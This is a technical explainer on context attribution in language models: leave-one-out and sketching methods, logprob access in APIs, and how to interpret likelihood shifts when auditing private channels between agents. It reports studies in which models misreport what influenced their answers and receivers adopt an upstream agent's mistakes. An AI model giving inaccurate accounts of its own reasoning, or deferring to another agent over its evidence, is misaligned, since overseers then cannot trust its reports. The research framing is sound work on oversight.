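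The biggest saving comes from scoring with a smaller model. Liu and colleagues used smaller Llama models to compute leave-one-out scores for answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These scores correlated with the large model's own at 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one. By the operation count above, the smallest model needs a seventieth of the large model's computation. A more careful version uses the small model only to choose candidates, then scores those with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten candidates included 85% of the parts that stood out in the large model's scores.

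Together, these methods were sometimes more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out scoring, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer. Smaller models are probably less reliable for measuring indirect influence between components. The correlations come from tests in which the model could read the source text directly, whereas in Lorup's masked system the influence travels through the hidden states of public words, and a smaller model computes its own hidden states. A smaller model might still be useful for choosing which cases to examine.

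Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid removing parts one at a time. They remove random subsets, so that each part has a 50% chance of staying, and record the probability p of the original answer each time. They then fit a linear model

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where vᵢ is 1 if part i stayed and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is that part's score. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This is reasonable because usually only a few parts affect a given statement, and it allows a good fit from fewer runs than there are parts. In one example, the context had 98 sentences and the fit used 32 runs, where exact leave-one-out would need 99 passes. Each run also processes only about half of the context.

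The weights and leave-one-out scores measure slightly different things. In the earlier example with two redundant constraints, leave-one-out scoring gave each constraint zero, although together they raised a French word's log-probability by 4. A plain linear fit to the log-probabilities over random subsets gives each a weight of 2, which adds up to the full effect, because removing one constraint lowers the log-probability by 4 in the half of cases where the other is also missing. *AttriBoT* reports matching the accuracy of *ContextCite* with far less computation, but it judged accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out scores, which favours a method designed to approximate them.

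Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, remove the need for new removals altogether once they have trained their method. They use removals on a set of training examples to learn how much to trust each attention head, one of the parallel attention operations within a layer. The score of a part of a new text is then a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

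$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here A is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to part i while the model writes the answer, and θ is the learned weight. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that use many removals per example, both for source texts and for a model's own reasoning. But text that a mask hides from the target always scores zero, so the method would miss all A-to-B influence in Lorup's masked model.

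### A number of calls that doesn't grow with the context

None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee of accuracy. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved one under an assumption about the model. Their method estimates all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, using on the order of

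$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

calls to the model. The length of the context doesn't appear in the formula. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls.

The method treats deletion as a matter of degree. Each part i of the context has a number wᵢ that runs from 0, fully present, to 1, fully deleted, and the program applies it by gradually masking attention to that part. Let φ(w) be the log-likelihood of a fixed target. Near the complete text, it can be written as

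$$\varphi(w) = \varphi(0) + \sum_i b_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} w_i w_j + \dots$$

Deleting only part i changes φ by bᵢ + Aᵢᵢ plus higher-order terms. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives every bᵢ in a single run. The table A is harder to compute, because it would have 100 million entries for a context with 10,000 parts.

Liaw and colleagues estimate the entries they need with random numbers. They draw a random complex number gⱼ for each part, with mean zero and a mean squared size of 1, and one call gives the product of A with the whole list g. Multiplying its i-th entry by the complex conjugate of gᵢ gives

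$$(Ag)_i\, \bar g_i = A_{ii} |g_i|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} A_{ij}\, g_j\, \bar g_i$$

Over many draws, the first term averages to Aᵢᵢ and the sum averages to zero. The same calls estimate all the diagonal entries, and a similar calculation handles the higher terms.

The assumption, called stability, limits how strong the interactions between parts can be. If T⁽ʳ⁾ is the array of coefficients for terms of degree r, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

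$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \qquad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1$$

where α must not grow with the length of the context. The coefficients therefore shrink quickly as the degree rises. The total amount of interaction is also limited, so only a limited number of parts can have very noisy estimates, however long the context is. The algorithm finds those parts and deletes each of them directly.

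A matching lower bound shows that any method that learns about the model only through such calls can do better by at most a constant factor. The bound doesn't apply to methods that use the network's internal structure in other ways.

One call takes considerably more compute than one forward pass. The program runs backpropagation with every number replaced by a short polynomial, which gives several orders of derivatives along the random direction. For polynomials with N terms, the compute required is proportional to N log N times that of an ordinary run.

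The constants in the proof are also large. For ε = 1/16 and a 5% chance of failure, they imply about 10,000 calls, so deleting each part in turn would take fewer calls for any context with fewer parts than that. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than needed in practice, and eight random draws per trial were enough in the experiment.

In that very small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave a Llama model with one billion parameters 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They deleted that passage directly and estimated the effects of the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four degrees they measured, which fits the assumption, but they kept the most important passage in place for this measurement. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that direct deletion may be faster at this size. The theorem covers only deletion, so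 a test with donor blocks would need a different formulation.

### Access to probabilities and private text

A likelihood test needs the log-probabilities of text that the researcher supplies, access to the private blocks, and a way to replace them with a donor block. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can have all three. Graph cuts and attention suppression also require control over the attention mask, and the sketching method requires gradients.

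Commercial interfaces offer much less. OpenAI's *Create completion* documents an older interface with options to return the prompt along with the output and to return log-probabilities for each chosen token and up to five likely alternatives. Using both options together is the usual way to score supplied text. The documentation names three models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002, but the combination reportedly works only with the last two. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page marks that model as deprecated.

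Some newer chat models return log-probabilities for the text they generate. These could supply the natural score, but not the score of the same text after a different prefix. To get that second score, a researcher could add the target to the prompt one token at a time and look for each next token in the list of likely alternatives. This takes one call per token and fails whenever the token is missing from the list, which is most likely for the improbable tokens that contribute most to the NLL.

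Even this access is shrinking. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user says they had to drop the log-probabilities option after switching from GPT-4o models to gpt-5-mini. According to a reply, no OpenAI reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models on January 14, 2027.

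Private reasoning is a separate obstacle. If a provider returns only a summary of a model's reasoning, researchers can't reconstruct the natural prefix, even with access to log-probabilities. The full test on OpenAI's reasoning models is therefore practical only for OpenAI. Outside researchers have to use models whose weights they can download.

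## What a likelihood shift shows and does not show

A researcher with open weights can run the whole test and still not know what the result means. In the bus-ticket example, putting the egg instructions in place of the private block made the verifier's reply 2.3 nats less likely. To conclude that the private block influenced the reply, we need several premises:

- The swap caused the drop, and rounding or a programming error did not.
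- The drop comes from losing the original block and not from what the substitute added.
- The reply depended on the block's meaning and not just on which words it contained.
- The scored probabilities describe the process that wrote the reply.
- A lower probability for this exact wording counts as influence on the verifier.

Any of these can fail, though some are much easier to defend than others.

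### From a drop to a claim of influence

Rounding and programming errors are the easiest explanations to rule out, by repeating identical runs and including a control where the shift must be zero, such as Lorup's graph cut.

The effect of the substitute is harder to rule out, because an incoherent donor text can lower the score by itself. But if an empty block and several donor texts on the same subject all lower the score, while a paraphrase of the original leaves it unchanged, the substitutes are unlikely to be the cause.

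The premise about meaning deserves more attention than it gets. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* restates an earlier finding about log-probabilities as the hypothesis that any token w becomes more likely, on average, as the next token after a query q just because it appeared in a context c.

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{for every } w \text{ in } c$$

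If the private block contains the word "cheaper", some of the 2.3 nats may come from repetition. A block about trams being cheaper to build than metros might have a similar effect. Repetition is a form of influence, since the block made the word likelier, but this is a weaker claim than saying the reply relied on the fare comparison. A donor that uses "cheaper" in an unrelated sentence would help distinguish repetition from reliance on the comparison.

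The premise about the scored probabilities is well justified when the model that scores the reply also sampled it with the same settings, because the average total delta then equals a KL divergence. The premise is much less justified for reference answers that the model would almost never write.

The last premise looks like the weakest, because the verifier wrote its reply only once and might have written it after the donor block too. But there is a limit to how often this can happen. Let p be the reply's probability after the original block and q its probability after the donor, and imagine running the model many times with the same random draws under both prefixes. The reply appears after the original block in a share p of the runs. It appears after both blocks in a share of at most q, because it appears after the donor no more often than that. So among the runs that produced the reply,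 the share in which the swap would have changed it is

$$\text{share changed} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{q}{p} = 1 - e^{-D}$$

where D is the total delta. For 2.3 nats, this is at least 90%. The weakness is that the bound concerns exact wording, so "Yes, it costs less overall" would count as a changed reply. For a four-word reply it's still a strong statement. For a long text it is much weaker than it looks, since almost any disturbance will change a word somewhere.

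### Small averages and single words

A delta of 0.05 nats per token, Lorup's later threshold, adds up to 15 nats over a 300-token target, which means the original block makes the text about 3.3 million times as likely as the donor does. But if one decisive word loses 2.3 nats and the other 299 tokens don't change, the mean is 0.008 nats per token, which is below the threshold, so the test records no influence.

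| Shifts in a 300-token target | Total (nats) | Mean per token | Largest shift at one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token shifts by 0.05 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One token shifts by 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.008 | 2.3 |
| 150 tokens shift by +1 and 150 by −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even a slight difference in style between the two blocks could produce the factor of three million, by making every word of the target a little less expected. The single word may matter far more to anyone who reads the verifier's reply. Reporting only totals wouldn't solve the problem, because totals grow with length and a long enough text will pass almost any fixed threshold. Researchers should report the mean, the total, the number of tokens and the shift at each token.

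There is fairly good evidence that averaging loses information. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied systems that look up passages, answer a question from them and cite them. To find out whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory, they replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that now gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original value had used its memory.

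They then compared ten ways of predicting these labels without the edit, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed token gave an average of 0.79 over six models. Averaging the same comparison over the sentence gave about 0.67 to 0.70, depending on the method.

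*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) found the same pattern on a coarser scale. Scoring each sentence separately, with and without the answer's sources, detected unsupported sentences better than giving the whole answer one score, raising AUROC by 0.033 to 0.071 on three benchmarks. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) examined which candidate next words become more likely when a model sees a whole story instead of only the latest part. A simple threshold on this gain in probability picked out more than half of the correct words in answers and fewer than 5% of the alternatives.

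Abbas and colleagues knew in advance which token was in dispute, but researchers running an influence test usually don't. A researcher who searches 300 tokens for the largest shift will find a sizeable one even if nothing important has changed. The researcher therefore needs to compare that shift with a baseline, such as the largest shift that a paraphrase of the block causes in the same target.

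### When a block matters but the score barely moves

A likelihood shift can mean less than it seems to, and a shift near zero is at least as easy to misread.

Suppose the visitor's question mentions that the pass is cheaper than four singles, and the proposer's private block repeats it. The probability of "cheaper" is 0.50 with both statements, 0.48 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. Swapping the block gives a total delta of only 0.04 nats. Yet the verifier's use of the word may have depended entirely on the trace of the private block, with the question having an effect only once that trace was gone.

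In another conversation, the proposer privately notes that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the verifier later writes "100". The model learned this fact in training, so it gives the number a probability of 0.99 after the original block and 0.98 after a donor block. The delta is 0.01 nats whether the verifier copied the number from the note or recalled it from training.

I think both deltas correctly measure whether the block made a difference, since the swap would have made almost none, but they don't show whether the verifier had access to the block.

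The second question is often the important one for an audit of private channels, because an open channel that now carries redundant information may later carry something new. Such an audit needs content that the verifier can't get elsewhere, like the invented names or random codes described earlier.

Real documents also repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark-building filter that masks each element of a page, keeps the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The filter kept 68% of the 115 questions whose fact had no copy elsewhere, but only 37% of the 30 whose fact was repeated. Benchmarks built this way contain too few redundant facts, so they probably make removal-based methods look better than they are.

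*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that adding up the effects of separate removals can also overstate the importance of repeated text, because each copy adds another removal to the sum. The paper's alternative measure credits a piece of context only with what the model can't recover from the rest. This clearly defines what the piece added, but by design it gives a redundant piece almost no credit, so it can't show whether the model used that piece.

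### What the model already knew

In July 2026, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested how prior knowledge affects attribution. The researchers trained a copy of each of three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They gave each original and its trained copy the same questions, with six passages per question. Three passages came from the training documents, and three drew on documents not used in this training. The researchers used four methods, including the leave-one-out method from *AttriBoT*, to score how much each passage contributed.

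After training, scores fell for the three methods that rely on the response's log-probability and changed only slightly for the fourth, which uses hidden states. The rankings of the passages also changed. Agreement between the two versions of a model was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and agreement near the top counts most. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest results are barely better than chance.

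The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages covered material from training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score could therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

The study counts a changed ranking as a failure, which is debatable. If a model no longer needs a passage, that passage's leave-one-out score should fall. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since passages with similar small effects can easily swap places. But the practical problem remains, because nobody can tell why a score is low from the score alone.

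Replacing a fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did, partly solves the problem. If the private block gives the boiling point as 90 °C and the verifier writes "90", the number must have come from the block. In their experiments, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, these answers had citations about as often as the others, so a reader couldn't have used citations to tell them apart.

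The edit can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The larger Qwen2.5-14B often detected the conflict, and in about a quarter of its records its output gave both values and disputed the source. An early version of the test edited the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

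Abbas and colleagues found that the best of the ten detectors got its signal from what the model predicted before it saw any passages. They conclude that the detector measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Bouke likewise found likelihood gaps least useful for short factual answers, which the scoring model could often supply from memory.

### Likelihood and behaviour

A shift in likelihood does not necessarily change what the model writes. Dalton gave the earliest and final checkpoints 100 sums, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers. Each checkpoint answered first without written reasoning, then after a complete chain of thought written by one of them. The program always picked the most probable token. The table gives the mean log-probability of the whole correct answer.

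| Checkpoint answering | Reasoning supplied | Mean log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | None | −0.154 | 99% |
| Final | None | −0.392 | 98% |
| Earliest | Earliest checkpoint's | −1.177 | 89% |
| Earliest | Final checkpoint's | −0.915 | 96% |
| Final | Earliest checkpoint's | −1.199 | 91% |
| Final | Final checkpoint's | −1.003 | 95% |

Without reasoning, the two checkpoints differed by 0.24 nats in mean log-probability but by only one correct answer. When the earliest checkpoint received the final checkpoint's reasoning in place of its own, its mean rose by 0.26 nats and it got seven more answers right. The size of a shift is evidently a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. The means are also sensitive to outliers, since a single sum whose correct answer had a log-probability of −24 would account for a gap of 0.24 nats across 100 sums.

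Some influence can be seen in the checkpoints' answers, even without measuring likelihoods. In ten cases, the earliest checkpoint's reasoning ended in a wrong answer to a sum that both the earliest and final checkpoints could solve without that reasoning. Given the reasoning, the earliest checkpoint repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the final checkpoint in seven.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) defines influence entirely by changed answers. A user's suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer with the suggestion, but at most once in four attempts without it. It counts as non-influential if the model doesn't adopt it, or gives the same answer at least three times in four without it. The paper doesn't score the remaining cases, in which the model gives that answer in two of the four attempts without the suggestion.

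This rule can miss large effects. Suppose a suggestion raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.9, a shift of 0.41 nats, and the model gives that answer. With four reruns, the rule would label the suggestion influential only 18% of the time and non-influential 48% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, so their "non-influential" label doesn't rule out that the model relied on the information internally.

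Counting changed answers needs no log-probabilities, so it works on closed models. Zhou and colleagues used it to check whether eleven frontier models could report what influenced their answers. Nine acknowledged a suggestion's influence in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of these cases, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Asking a model what influenced it is therefore no replacement for an intervention.

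Changed answers also show which answer gained probability. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving model its own evidence and either showed or hid a message from an upstream agent. Across five benchmarks and five receivers, the receiver answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases. With the message, it got 297 of them wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for one combination of benchmark and receiver. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers checked, the new answer was the upstream agent's mistake. A likelihood test on the correct answer would have shown that it lost probability, but not which answer gained it.

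Some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the message. To check this, Gong and colleagues used the same number of model calls with and without it. On a database query-writing task, one receiver abandoned 17 correct answers with the message and 2 without it, so chance explains few of the changes.

A study of a deployed system should ideally report both measures, since a weak channel may shift likelihoods before it changes any answer.

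### Detecting facts that a summary leaves out

Researchers rarely know in advance which texts should respond to a swap. Summaries are one exception, because a researcher can take a summary that includes a certain fact and write a second version that omits it. If the researcher then changes that fact in the source, the first version should lose more likelihood than the second.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 such pairs from 68 meeting transcripts. In one pair, one summary said that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and the other said only "a large share". The researchers changed the figure in the transcript to two thirds, one half or one third, and scored both fixed summaries with teacher forcing before and after each change. They measured the influence delta per token, averaged over up to three replacements. A small delta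 suggests that the summary omits the fact.

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of summary. In the shuffled control, the edits came from other examples. The last column subtracts the effect of rewording the fact without changing its meaning, which was possible for 76 of the pairs.

| Scoring model | One replacement | Average of replacements | Shuffled edits | After subtracting rewording |
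|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.553 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.543 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.533 | 0.624 |

The best method that compared only the texts reached 0.640, using a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Scoring the summary after the unedited transcript gave 0.581 to 0.603, so nearly all of the signal comes from comparing two prefixes.

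An AUROC of 0.825 means the method ranks a random pair of summaries, one with its fact and one without, in the wrong order 17.5% of the time. It did better on matched pairs, where Falcon-7B got 8 of 80 wrong with averaged replacements and 12 of 80 with a single replacement. But an influence test usually has only one text, with no matched partner, so the 17.5% error rate is more relevant.

The controls show that the edit has to change the right fact, since deleting an unrelated passage left the AUROC near 0.5. For this task, at least, deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it with a carefully constructed substitute.

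The rewording results are less encouraging. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source lowered the likelihood of the summary with the fact by 0.046 nats per token more than its partner's. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" should have had no such effect, but it reversed the order of the two. Summaries often reuse the source's words, so the method is probably detecting repetition in part, as the entrainment hypothesis would predict. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another also lowers accuracy, so the last column may overstate the problem.

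Vague wording caused errors as well. When the source changed from "two years" to "four years", the summary with "two years" should have lost more likelihood than the one with "several years", but it lost slightly less. An automated check of the benchmark found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs and flagged another 16 for human review. Leaving out the 12 hardly changed the results.

Karkehabadi and colleagues provide good evidence that a likelihood shift can track a specific fact. They provide less evidence about influence, because the scoring models didn't write the summaries. Their test has known answers for whether a text contains a fact, but not for whether the source caused a model to write it.

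### Influence, benefit and harm

Even a well-supported finding of influence doesn't show that anything went wrong. Lorup stresses that the test measures influence on likelihood, not harm, and that the result has to be judged against the system's information policy, which sets what each part may learn from the others. The same A-to-B delta can be desirable under one policy and a fault under another.

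| Policy for the verifier | Clearly positive delta | Delta near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Build on all of the proposer's work | The channel works as intended | The private work may be going to waste |
| Use only the words of the public statement | Hidden states carry more than the policy allows | No sign of a violation |
| Judge the answer independently | The verifier's independence is in doubt | The public words may still sway the verdict |

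Designers should settle the policy before they run the test. Otherwise they may be tempted to call any positive delta a leak, or to excuse one as ordinary communication.

Whether a permitted message does harm depends largely on whether it is correct. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, messages changed the accuracy of receivers that had their own evidence by only −0.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3. The average was near zero because accuracy rose when the upstream agent was right and fell when it was wrong. Likelihood scores also don't show whether a message helps, since a model can be highly sensitive to a message that doesn't improve its accuracy.

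A message that ends in a wrong answer can still help the receiver. With one strong upstream model, kimi-k2.6, such messages raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points on a set of questions that require several facts. Accuracy rose by 19.1 points on the questions the receiver couldn't answer alone and fell by 22.8 points on those it could. When a wrong message helped, its reasoning usually contained the correct answer.

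Blocking an influential channel can therefore do more harm than leaving it open. Removing messages from a correct upstream agent lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Gong and colleagues estimate that on the database task, where 61% of upstream answers were wrong, removing suspect messages helps overall only if at least 66% of the removed messages are wrong. On a benchmark where only 13% of upstream answers were wrong, the threshold is 94%.
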